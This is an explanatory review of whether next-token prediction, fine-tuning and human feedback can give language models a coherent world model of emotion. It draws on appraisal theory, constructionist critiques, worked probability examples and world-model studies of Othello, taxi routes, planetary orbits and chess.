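# Can next-token prediction, fine-tuning and human feedback give language models a coherent world model of emotion?

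## How emotions are explained and how language models are trained

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They name the emotions of people in stories, usually sensibly, and respond appropriately to distressed users. Researchers disagree about how the models do this. Training may have given them a consistent internal representation of how situations, people's evaluations of those situations, and emotions are related, or it may have given them a huge stock of phrases that tend to occur near one another. This dispute is about whether models understand emotion, which is a separate question from whether they feel anything.

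The question in its present form comes from the last paragraph of *Do Machines Think Emotionally?* (August 2025), in which Bhattacharyya, Craig and colleagues ask whether next-token prediction, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback are "adequate for instilling coherent world models of emotion". They had seven models rate about three hundred everyday scenarios as if the events were happening to them, and found the ratings broadly human-like, but less reliably so for emotions such as hope and challenge. A world model of emotion, in this sense, is an internal structure linking situations, evaluations, emotions and behaviour that can support predictions, explanations and answers to "what if" questions. It is coherent if those answers stay compatible when the wording or context changes.

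The experiments behind the remark do not directly test the doubt it expresses, because they compared seven models with one another, not one model before and after a stage of training. So the paper does not establish which of the three methods, if any, is at fault.

### Appraisal theory

The study rests on a psychological theory in which emotions arise from a person's evaluation of an event, called an appraisal, and not from the event alone. In *Emotionally Aligned?*, Hota, Zhang and Jokinen give the example of two sports fans at the same championship, one sad that his team lost and the other happy that his team won.

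A student who fails an exam and thinks she would have passed if she had studied more will probably feel guilty. A student who fails the same exam but thinks no amount of study would have helped will probably feel sad. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly this pair to introduce appraisal theory. In the paper's version, both situations are unpleasant and predictable, and the only appraisal that differs is self-agency, meaning whether the person sees the outcome as her own doing.

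Bhattacharyya and colleagues took their list of appraisals from a 1985 study by the psychologists Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth. Smith and Ellsworth began with eight appraisal dimensions, or scales for evaluating a situation: pleasantness, anticipated effort, attention, certainty, responsibility, control, legitimacy (roughly, fairness) and perceived obstacles. They asked participants to recall past experiences of fifteen emotions and rate the remembered situations on these scales. They then looked for groups of ratings that rose and fell together.

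*From Appraisal to Emotion* (Ellsworth and Smith, 1988) reports that participants' ratings yielded six independent dimensions. Four of them, pleasantness, effort, attention and certainty, matched the dimensions originally proposed. Responsibility and control are logically distinct, since someone who forgets to set the brakes on a steep hill can be responsible for a car that nobody controls any more. But the ratings did not separate them in this way, and instead formed two other dimensions, human agency and situational control. Human agency runs from "I did this" to "someone else did this", and situational control runs from control by a human being to control by impersonal circumstances. Fairness did not emerge as a separate dimension, because in unpleasant situations participants who blamed someone else also tended to call the situation unfair.

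Each emotion then has an appraisal profile, the pattern of its ratings across all the dimensions. Hofmann, Troiano and colleagues (2020), in *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text*, reprint the 1985 scores for several emotions, four of which matter most here:

| Emotion | Unpleasantness | Own agency (negative: another's) | Uncertainty | Attention | Effort | Control by circumstances |
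|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.85 | −0.94 | −0.29 | 0.12 | 0.53 | −0.96 |
| Guilt | 0.60 | 1.31 | −0.15 | −0.36 | 0.00 | −0.29 |
| Sadness | 0.87 | −0.36 | 0.00 | −0.21 | −0.14 | 1.15 |
| Fear | 0.44 | −0.17 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

These are component scores, so zero marks the middle of the sample, not a neutral answer. The scores in the last column fit the 1988 definition, control by impersonal circumstances, much better than Hofmann and colleagues' description, the person's own ability to cope with the situation. Under their description, sad people would feel the most in control.

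The exam can produce all four emotions in the table. The student who could have studied more has the guilt profile, with its very high score for her own agency. The student who could have done nothing has the sadness profile, in which circumstances control the outcome. If he then learns that the teacher set questions from the wrong syllabus, the same mark is just as unpleasant, but now a person is to blame, so anger fits better. The night before the results, when neither student knew the outcome, both would probably have felt fear.

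When Smith and Ellsworth considered all fifteen emotions together, pleasantness explained more of the variation than any other dimension. The negative emotions, however, differed from one another mainly in agency and little in pleasantness. Shame and guilt still had very similar profiles, as did anger and contempt.

### Valence and arousal

A simpler scheme describes feelings on only two scales, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is). Many psychologists call a blend of the two "core affect" and think emotions are built from it.

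The two scales, valence and arousal, separate joy from misery and panic from boredom, but they work poorly for the exam example. Both students feel bad and neither need be especially agitated, so the scales place them close together and leave out the fact that distinguishes them. Anger and fear are hard to separate for the same reason, since both are unpleasant and high in arousal. Hofmann and colleagues add that "valence" can mean a quality of the event or a quality of the feeling, whereas appraisals are clearly about the event. A language model could therefore represent valence very well without capturing why one student feels guilty and the other sad.

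### How firm the profiles are

The 1985 participants were remembering fairly pure cases of each emotion, but the profiles were less consistent when Smith and Ellsworth studied emotions as people felt them. In a study published in 1987, they questioned students before a midterm exam and again when the grades came back. A majority reported blends of two or more emotions. Anger still went with unpleasantness and another person's agency, but no longer with effort or certainty. Guilt did not reliably go with self-agency, and no student reported feeling particularly sad, so the guilty student and the sad student in the exam example only illustrate the theory. Ellsworth and Smith suggest that the setting may explain the result for guilt.

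The 1988 study reversed the procedure. Ellsworth and Smith asked 240 Stanford undergraduates to recall an unpleasant experience that fitted one of ten appraisals, such as feeling responsible for what was happening or being in a situation determined by circumstances beyond anyone's control. The request contained no emotion words. The students then rated the experience on 19 appraisal scales and rated how well each of 25 emotional adjectives described their feelings. As predicted, levels of anger, guilt and sadness differed between situations that differed in agency or situational control. Situations that differed in certainty or attention did not produce the predicted emotional differences. The results therefore support the distinction between guilt and sadness more than the link between fear and uncertainty.

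Research across the field moderately supports the links between appraisals and emotions. *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions* (Yeo and Ong, 2024) pooled 309 studies covering 47 appraisals and 63 emotions. It found that 75% of the links that earlier researchers had hypothesised were statistically significant, with an average correlation of 0.33. At that size, one appraisal alone accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in one emotion. Profiles that combine several appraisals can predict an emotion better, but they shouldn't be expected to identify it every time.

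The psychologists Roseman and Spindel point out that Smith and Ellsworth, among others, related patterns of appraisal to emotions without necessarily claiming that the appraisals cause the emotions. An emotion may also cause an appraisal, as when a person who already feels guilty judges that a failure was her own doing.

### The constructionist objection

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, rejects the idea that an emotion has a fixed profile. In *Psychological Construction*, she traces the conventional approach of treating emotions as natural kinds to seventeenth-century mental philosophy. She wants psychologists to think of an emotion the way a Darwinian biologist thinks of a species, as a population of varied individuals with no shared essence.

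On her account, people use learned concepts to categorise their core affect and momentary sensations as "fear" or "guilt" in context. Instances of an emotion differ because situations, personal histories and cultures differ. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, a 2026 article in this tradition, gives the example that fear of heights has different features from fear of spiders or of social encounters. Much of the argument has been about the body. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls the idea that each emotion has its own diagnostic pattern of bodily activity the "fingerprints hypothesis", and says that causal versions of appraisal theory often assume it. Decades of brain imaging, facial coding and physiological measurement have not yet produced a reliable fingerprint, and *Using the theory of constructed emotion to inform the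 study of cognition-emotion interactions* suggests that there may not be one.

This difference affects how one grades a language model. If a model rates twenty different scenarios of guilt and gives almost the same appraisal profile each time, an appraisal theorist may see a well-organised concept. A constructionist may see a stereotype, since guilt over a failed exam and guilt over a neglected parent ought to differ. If the ratings vary a lot, the appraisal theorist may see a poorly organised concept and the constructionist may see sensitivity to context. The amount of variation is therefore not enough to judge the model, and one also has to check whether the ratings vary with the situations.

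The two camps differ less than their slogans do. Ellsworth and Smith themselves concluded that some appraisals are central to an emotion and others peripheral. For example, a person can be angry without seeing the situation as certain or as requiring effort, as long as they blame someone else for it. Barrett goes further and holds that even the central appraisals can be absent.

### Pretraining and mid-training

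Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network, so as to lower a score called the loss. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the material is a vast body of text and the loss is next-token cross-entropy. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

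Here $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a student in a story admits that she could have passed if she had studied more, and the next word is "guilty". If the model gave "guilty" a probability of 0.05, that token adds about 3.0 to the sum. If the probability was 0.5, it adds about 0.7. Training adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the sum, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

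No term in the formula refers to emotion. Anything that helps the model predict the next word lowers the loss, whether it is a grasp of the student's appraisal or a habit of putting "guilty" after "could have studied more". If both give the same predictions, the loss is the same.

The training text contains a great deal about emotion. Novelists describe what happens to a character and then what she feels or does. On forums, people complain about exams and strangers console or scold them. The data almost certainly also include psychology textbooks that explain appraisal theory, so a model may be able to recite Smith and Ellsworth's theory without applying it.

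Ordinary text seldom states all of the writer's appraisals. Hofmann and colleagues took 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, hid the emotion label, and had three annotators judge how the writer had probably appraised each event. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the annotators reached 0.89 for pleasantness and 0.63 for responsibility, but only 0.31 for certainty. So readers can often tell from a text whether an event was pleasant, and fairly often who was responsible, but they have to guess how certain the writer was. A model that learns from such text faces the same gaps, though it has far more examples to fill them from.

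In the next stage, mid-training, developers keep the next-token loss but replace the broad body of text with a smaller, curated one, often rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Because the loss function is the same, any change in the model's abilities comes from the new data and the extra training. A mix that leans towards mathematics contains few descriptions of emotions such as a student's guilt, but its many step-by-step explanations might indirectly help the model with emotion.

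### Supervised fine-tuning

Everything after this point goes by the name of post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts and pair each with an answer they want. The loss is again cross-entropy, counted only over the tokens of the chosen answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right],$$

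where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the collected pairs. Supervised fine-tuning and next-token prediction are therefore less distinct than a list of three methods makes them sound. The mathematics is the same, and the difference lies in who wrote the text and why.

For emotion, the answers tend to be either labels or conversations. A data set for emotion classification pairs a description of an event with one word from a fixed list, and the loss falls when the model predicts "guilt" after the story of the exam, however it arrived at that word. As an example of conversations, Hota and colleagues mention EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of exchanges about emotional situations, from which a model can learn what a caring reply sounds like.

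Bhattacharyya and colleagues are sceptical of the single label, and the midterm study gives their view some support. If most students feel a blend of emotions, a data set with one word per student leaves out part of what they feel. It also leaves out the reason. But both problems are in the data, since the SFT formula does not require one-word answers. If the chosen answer explained that the student feels guilty because she sees the failure as her own doing, the loss would also cover every token of that explanation.

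### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) departs from the imitation of text. In its usual form it has two steps. First, human raters read a prompt $x$ with two candidate answers and pick the better one. Call the preferred answer $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. Developers then train a separate network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to give each answer a score such that the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

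$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a predicted probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training the reward model means minimising $-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$, averaged over all the pairs the raters compared.

In the second step the language model writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and training raises the expected score while penalising drift from the starting model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning:

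$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the starting model $p_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without this term, a model can drift into odd text that scores well. The penalty applies to the model's outputs and doesn't directly constrain how the network computes them.

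The raters' approval is the only information about emotion that this stage provides. If the guilty student writes to a chatbot about her exam, one reply might tell her that she could not have done anything differently, while another might accept that she regrets not studying and help her plan for the resit. The first reply gets her appraisal wrong, since she has just said that she could have passed. A rater may still prefer it because it is kinder, and then the reward model learns to score comfort above accuracy. A more careful rater would teach it the opposite. Hota and colleagues credit this kind of training, together with fine-tuning on empathetic conversations, with substantial gains in the emotional appropriateness of models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Raters can see whether a reply is appropriate, but they do not assess whether the model understood why the student felt guilty.

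Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics and programming, where a program rather than a rater supplies the reward. Questions about the student's guilt don't have answers that a program can check this way, so this training can affect how a model handles emotion only indirectly, by changing how it reasons before it replies.

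## What a coherent world model of emotion would have to do

A loose standard for a coherent world model of emotion is that a language model's answers are compatible with one another. A stricter standard, which a model could clearly fail, has two requirements. A single set of links from situations to appraisals to emotions to behaviour must account for the model's answers to every kind of question about them, and the model must use those links to produce the answers. This standard is based on work in cognitive science that describes ordinary people's understanding of emotion as a small causal theory.

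### People's everyday theory of emotion

Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, describe an intuitive theory of emotion. An observer assumes that an event, together with a person's beliefs and desires, causes an emotion, which then causes facial expressions and actions. The observer infers the emotion by appraising the event from the person's point of view. If Bob knows that Sally wants a promotion, he expects her to be pleased when she receives a glowing review. If he also knows that she did not expect the review, he expects her to be surprised as well. Bob may be wrong about Sally, and his theory of emotion may be wrong, but he still uses it to predict her feelings and actions.

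The same theory answers questions in several directions. Ong and colleagues wrote out all 47 inferences about emotion that their causal graph allows, removed 26 that reduce to simpler ones, and sorted the other 21 into six categories, such as recognising an emotion from a face or working back from an emotion to its cause. They added counterfactual reasoning as a seventh. For working back from an emotion $e$ to the outcome $o$ that caused it, they use Bayes's rule:

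$$P(o \mid e) \propto P(e \mid o)\,P(o).$$

An outcome is a good explanation for a person's emotion if it was likely to happen in the first place and likely to cause that emotion. If a friend is sad, a failed exam is a reasonable guess while she is a student, but not after she has graduated.

In experiments with gambles, the same researchers found that people's predictions of a gambler's feelings depended on the amount won and on how it compared with the gamble's expected value. People expected a shortfall to hurt more than a windfall would please. When participants inferred an unseen outcome from the gambler's emotions, Bayes's rule accurately predicted their answers, so their judgements from cause to emotion were consistent with their judgements from emotion to cause. Researchers can test a language model for the same consistency.

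### A failed exam in numbers

Suppose a short text says that a student failed an exam and told a friend, "I should have started earlier." Let $R$ mean that she holds herself responsible, and let $t$ be her remark. The following numbers are invented. Of students who fail, 40% hold themselves responsible. Those who do make such a remark 30% of the time, and the others make it 5% of the time. Then

$$P(R \mid t) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.30}{0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.6 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.12}{0.15} = 0.8.$$

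The next step needs the probability of each main emotion given her appraisal:

| | Guilt | Sadness | Another emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds herself responsible | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Does not | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If we also assume that the remark bears on her emotion only through her appraisal, the probability of guilt is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.58$, and the probability of sadness is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.28$.

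Suppose instead that the student spent the two weeks before the exam in hospital and then made the same remark. If only 10% of students in that position hold themselves responsible, the remark raises the probability that she does to $0.03 / (0.03 + 0.045) = 0.4$. The probability of guilt falls to 0.34 and that of sadness rises to 0.44, so sadness is now the better guess. The emotion table stays the same because the hospital stay affects her emotion through her appraisal.

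The same quantities also give explanations. If the original student turns out to feel guilty, the probability that she holds herself responsible rises from 80% to $0.56/0.58$, or about 97%, so "she thinks it was her own doing" is a very good explanation of her guilt. If she turns out to be sad, that probability drops from 80% to 57%.

A counterfactual question might be whether a particular student who held herself responsible and felt guilty would have felt guilty even if she had not held herself responsible. She might, for example, be prone to guilt. The table puts guilt at 10% among students like her who do not hold themselves responsible, which limits the answer but does not determine it. If students who blame themselves are not more guilt-prone to begin with, the probability that she would still have felt guilty is between zero and 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. A model that put it at 60% would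 contradict its own table.

Researchers can test a language model's coherence without human data by looking for contradictions of this kind. They can ask the model separately how likely the student is to blame herself, and how likely she is to feel guilty if she does, if she doesn't, and overall. If the first three answers are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the fourth has to be close to 0.58. An answer of 0.9 would contradict the second and third answers however likely she was to blame herself, because the overall probability has to lie between them.

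### Predicting emotions in a television game

Real appraisals involve more than one yes-or-no question. The most detailed working model of an intuitive theory is in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023). It uses situations from the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

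Their program starts from a player's choice and infers what he probably wanted and expected: how much he cares about money, about ending up ahead of or behind the other player, and about how all this looks to the audience. It then computes 19 appraisals of the outcome, which cover what it was worth to him, how far it departed from his expectations, and how things would have gone if he or his opponent had chosen differently. Finally, it turns the appraisals into predictions for 20 emotions, using weights fitted to the predictions of 554 human observers.

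When the opponent steals, the player leaves with nothing, whether he chose to split or steal. These observers still expected more envy and contempt from a player who had offered to split, and more guilt from one who had tried to steal. To test the program, Houlihan and colleagues asked 1,512 observers about twenty specific players, each with a photograph and a short description, such as a doctor volunteering in South Africa or a software engineer at Google. The program scored 0.854 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. A version without inferences from the player's choice scored 0.762, and one that included only money scored 0.663.

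The reduced versions do fairly well overall, but much worse at predicting how observers' expectations for a particular player differ from those for an unspecified one. For instance, observers expected the engineer to feel more envy than a city councilman in the same position, because they thought the engineer cared more about not being taken advantage of. The full program scored 0.439 on these differences, the version without inference from choices 0.089, and the money-only version 0.116. A system can therefore get the average emotions nearly right while barely accounting for who is feeling them. The study measured agreement with observers, not what the players felt, so it doesn't show that the observers were right about the players.

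### Six requirements

The exam and the game show suggest most of what a coherent world model of emotion has to do. It also has to transfer to new situations and play a causal role inside the language model, two requirements that come mainly from research on games and maps.

| Requirement | What it would mean for the student |
|---|---|
| Accurate prediction | The model predicts what such students actually feel and do next |
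| Agreement across question formats | A numerical rating, a choice of one word and a continuation of the story all favour guilt |
| Correct response to changed appraisals | The hospital stay moves the prediction towards sadness, and the colour of her bag does not move it |
| Transfer to new situations | The same links hold for a missed deadline at work, or for the question of whether she will apologise |
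| Allowance for differences between people | A student who always blames herself gets a different prediction from one who never does |
| Causal use inside the model | Altering the internal representation of her responsibility alters the predicted emotion to match |

Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing another. A system that answers "sadness" to everything is consistent across formats but useless for predicting emotions. One that has memorised the usual emotion for each kind of event predicts well in typical cases but fails when someone appraises the event differently.

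A language model's response to changed appraisals is hard to test because a rewritten story often differs from the original in more than one way. In *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) limited this problem by keeping the story the same and changing only the reasoning that came with it. They collected real emotional experiences, along with the reasoning of the people who had them and of outside observers. Where a person and an observer had rated an appraisal on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint, they swapped one's reasoning for the other's and checked whether a model's predictions changed as the human ratings had. Across six models, those better at predicting emotions were not always more sensitive to the swap.

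Context cannot explain away every inconsistency in a model's predictions. If the predicted emotion changes because the answer options are reordered, no theory of emotion, constructionist or otherwise, justifies the change.

### Lessons from Othello, taxis and planets

Emotion has no fixed rules to check a model against, so much of what researchers know about testing world models comes from domains that do. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language model on transcripts of the board game Othello. The transcripts contained only sequences of moves, without the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random legal games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this, because when one of the four possible opening moves was chosen and every game starting with it was left out of training,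 still only 0.02% of the model's predictions were illegal.

The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activations. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7%, against about 26% for an untrained network. In a more important experiment, the researchers altered the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped, and the model's predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal on the altered board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that the network encodes squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and that vector addition is enough to control its behaviour. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found very similar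 board features in all seven language models they tested. But when the models had to predict two moves in a row, error rates rose from below 0.1% to between 2.8% and 6.2%, even with the most training data.

Next-token prediction can produce an internal model of a world that the text never describes, but good predictions do not show that it has. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. In a version of Connect 4 with columns 1,000 places high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves in over 99% of positions because columns are so rarely full.

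They used two better tests. The first checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two different sequences that lead to the same state. The second checks whether it finds the continuations that distinguish two sequences leading to different states. They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for Manhattan taxi journeys. The model trained on shortest routes gave valid next turns almost 100% of the time, and a probe could read the current intersection with 91% accuracy. But it scored 0.10 out of 1 for treating two routes to the same place alike. A map reconstructed from the output of another model, trained on random routes, had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. The shortest-route model also handled detours poorly. When the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with the valid turn it rated least likely, the share of valid journeys fell from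 99% to 6%.

Similar tests apply to emotion. Two stories that leave a student with the same view of her failure should lead to the same expectations about what she does next, however different the wording. Guilt and sadness may both be followed by tears, so a test that stops at the next sentence could miss a confusion between them that would only matter later, when the guilty student apologises and the sad one withdraws. Language models have a poor record on this sort of test outside emotion too. Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved all of their puzzles about seating three people, but scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike. The result shows that a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, but it is weaker evidence about current models because GPT-4 is old by now.

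The transfer requirement comes mainly from a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted orbits almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a model that had learned Newton's mechanics. The forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. In Othello, the same team found that models fine-tuned to output the board often got it wrong but had recovered "enough of" it to work out the legal next moves. A language model might likewise have only enough of a theory of emotion to continue a story plausibly. The general problem, which *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) states mathematically, is that several sets of hidden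 variables can fit the same observations equally well.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that this is not a flaw in prediction as a training method. The earlier network had received positions as thousands of separate tokens, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were near each other, and learned it badly. When Liu and colleagues supplied continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, a standard network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, the network, still trained by prediction, developed a representation of Newtonian forces. This result weakens the general claim that prediction cannot produce a world model. However, limiting the input to recent positions has no obvious counterpart for emotion, where something said years ago can matter.

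The best warning against trusting probes alone comes from a study of chess models. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) had an opponent play legal moves chosen to trick the models into illegal replies, which worked on all 24 models. One model, trained by next-token prediction on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the legal moves the model rated most likely, and in 97% when the opponent tried to provoke one. The researchers also had the opponent choose moves to make the probe misread the board. If the model relied on that board to choose its moves, this should have caused many illegal moves. The model made an illegal move in 54% of these games, compared with 67% when the opponent moved at random. They conclude that in most of their models, the board that a probe can read has no causal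 role in the predictions.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn these lessons into conditions. A simple function, such as a linear probe, must be able to read the world model from the network's activations but not directly from the input, since otherwise the network has not computed it. The training task must not explicitly require the world model, and changing the world model must change the network's output. Under these conditions, a probe that finds guilt after the text has used the word "guilty" shows very little about whether the network has a world model of emotion. The same is true of finding emotion categories inside a network fine-tuned to name them.

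Their main example is a single neuron that other researchers found in 2017 in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and fixing its value made the network write positive or negative text. It meets the causal condition, but it represents only something like valence, which is much too coarse to distinguish the guilty student from the sad one.

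Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the internal condition is needed. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require it because a lookup table could play perfect noughts and crosses without modelling anything, while Vafa and colleagues test only a model's behaviour. The difference matters less for emotion, because no table could list every story people might tell. Success on enough new and altered situations would therefore be strong evidence of internal structure. Examining a model's internals matters most when there are few tests, or when the training data may have included similar examples.

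### Coherence and human-likeness

Most studies of emotion in language models compare the models' answers with people's, which doesn't test whether the answers are consistent with one another. Accurate prediction and coherence have to be separate requirements, because a system could be coherent and still be wrong about people. Suppose a system swapped the two entries in the guilt column of the exam table, so that guilt had a probability of 0.1 when the student holds herself responsible and 0.7 when she does not. It would put the overall probability that she feels guilty at 0.22, and it could give explanations and counterfactuals consistent with those wrong numbers.

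Accuracy can be judged against what observers expect a person to feel or against what the person reports. These can differ. In the study by Sun and colleagues, observers tended to rate events as more urgent than the people who had lived through them did.

Observers also disagree with one another. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) built 1,280 questions from a causal template of outcomes, appraisals, emotions and expressions. The study hid one element in each question and asked 567 people to infer it. When the hidden element was one of four emotions and the question was in text only, people matched the majority choice of the other participants 64% of the time in one set of scenarios and 69% in another. In the second set, the emotion the researchers assigned from psychological theory matched people's choices only 41% of the time. The three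 language models tested agreed with the majority about as often as individual people did, and sometimes more often. This is good evidence that the models' answers are human-like, but it doesn't show whether they are coherent, because the study scored each question separately and didn't check whether a model's answers were compatible with one another.

People may fail that test themselves. Under the intuitive theory, someone who sees a face $f$ in a situation $s$ should combine the two by the formula

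$$P(e \mid s, f) \propto \frac{P(e \mid s)\,P(e \mid f)}{P(e)},$$

but *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* reports that people integrate the two only to a limited degree, and that the degree depends on the emotion and on the person.

People's average answers can be incoherent even if each person's answers are coherent. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 0.9 probability that a failing student blames herself, and that the probability of guilt is 0.8 if she does and zero if she doesn't. Ben puts the probability of self-blame at 0.1 and of guilt at 0.4 either way. Ann should then expect guilt with probability 0.72 and Ben with probability 0.4, which averages 0.56. But averaging their other answers first and calculating guilt from those gives 0.40. A language model that reproduced all the averages exactly would therefore give inconsistent answers. To test coherence,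 researchers need to ask the same model the linked questions in the same role, and compare its answers with one another before comparing them with anyone else's.

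## The case that standard training teaches fluency without structure

The strongest sceptical position accepts that language models handle emotion fluently and explains this without a world model. Pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts text, and models with very different internals can predict equally well. People write about emotion in conventional ways, so knowing which words go with which situations is enough to predict nearly all of the text. Fine-tuning on single emotion words adds little information about appraisals, and RLHF trains a model to please raters, who may prefer a warm reply to an accurate one. On this view, no stage of training requires a structured account of emotion, so a model can finish training without acquiring one.

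### Two predictors with almost the same loss

Suppose every story in a collection is about a student who fails an exam, and mentions whether she studied and whether her teacher set questions from the right syllabus. A table of associations could predict her emotion: guilt if she did not study, anger if she studied but the questions came from the wrong syllabus, and sadness otherwise.

Another way to predict her emotion is to use a small causal model, which first determines whether studying would have changed the result. It predicts guilt if she did not study and studying would have helped. Otherwise it predicts anger if somebody else caused the failure, and sadness if nobody did.

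| Did she study? | Syllabus | Table of associations | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Right | Guilt | Guilt |
| Yes | Right | Sadness | Sadness |
| Yes | Wrong | Anger | Anger |
| No | Wrong | Guilt | Anger |

They differ only on the student who did not study for an exam that she would have failed anyway. Say that the causal model is right about her, that each predictor gives its chosen emotion a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, and that one story in 10,000 is of this kind. On such a story the table's expected loss is higher by

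$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.05} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.9} = 0.85\ln 18 \approx 2.46.$$

That is a large error, but averaged over the whole collection it adds about 0.00025 to the loss of 0.39 that is unavoidable even for the causal model. If the collection contains no such story, the difference in loss is exactly zero.

The predictors still differ in what they can do. If a student who feels guilty about not studying learns that the questions came from the wrong syllabus, the causal model changes its prediction to anger, while the table still predicts guilt.

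Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a general version of this point. Suppose a model sorts the possible states of the world into groups and predicts the next token from the group and the preceding text. The lowest loss it can reach is

$$L^* = H(Y \mid C, W) + \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\sum_x \pi_x\, \mathrm{JS}_x(c)\Big].$$

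The first term is the uncertainty about the next token $Y$ that remains when the context $C$ and the true state $W$ are known. The second is the loss added by merging states. For each group $x$ of merged states, which has probability $\pi_x$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence $\mathrm{JS}_x(c)$ measures how much the next-token probabilities differ among the states in the group. The added loss is zero exactly when the merged states lead to the same next-token probabilities in practically every training context. The table of associations merges two kinds of student who did not study, which adds about 0.00025 to the loss. Dalla Riva predicts that when there is pressure to keep a representation simple, the distinctions that reduce the loss least will be dropped first.

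The theorem also implies that a model with the lowest possible loss would keep every distinction that affects the training text, however slightly. A sceptic therefore has to argue either that the distinction doesn't affect the text or that real training stops short of the minimum. In one of Dalla Riva's own experiments, which used very small networks, prediction alone was enough to learn a distinction. A network trained on code in the programming language Lisp learned to predict correctly bracketed code better than the same code with its brackets shuffled, although nobody had labelled any code as correct. Its score for telling the two apart was about zero when the training code had no brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of it did (a far larger share than one story in 10,000), and 0.78 when all of it did.

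There is good evidence that this kind of freedom also exists in larger networks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes predictors that did equally well on held-out data but behaved very differently in use, with examples from computer vision, medical imaging and language processing. Another example is the Othello networks of Vafa and colleagues, which often recovered only enough of the board to work out the legal moves.

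The planetary networks of Liu and colleagues are an even better example for the sceptic. The network that fitted ellipses to a long run of positions was less mechanistic than the one that represented forces, but it made more accurate predictions because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise.

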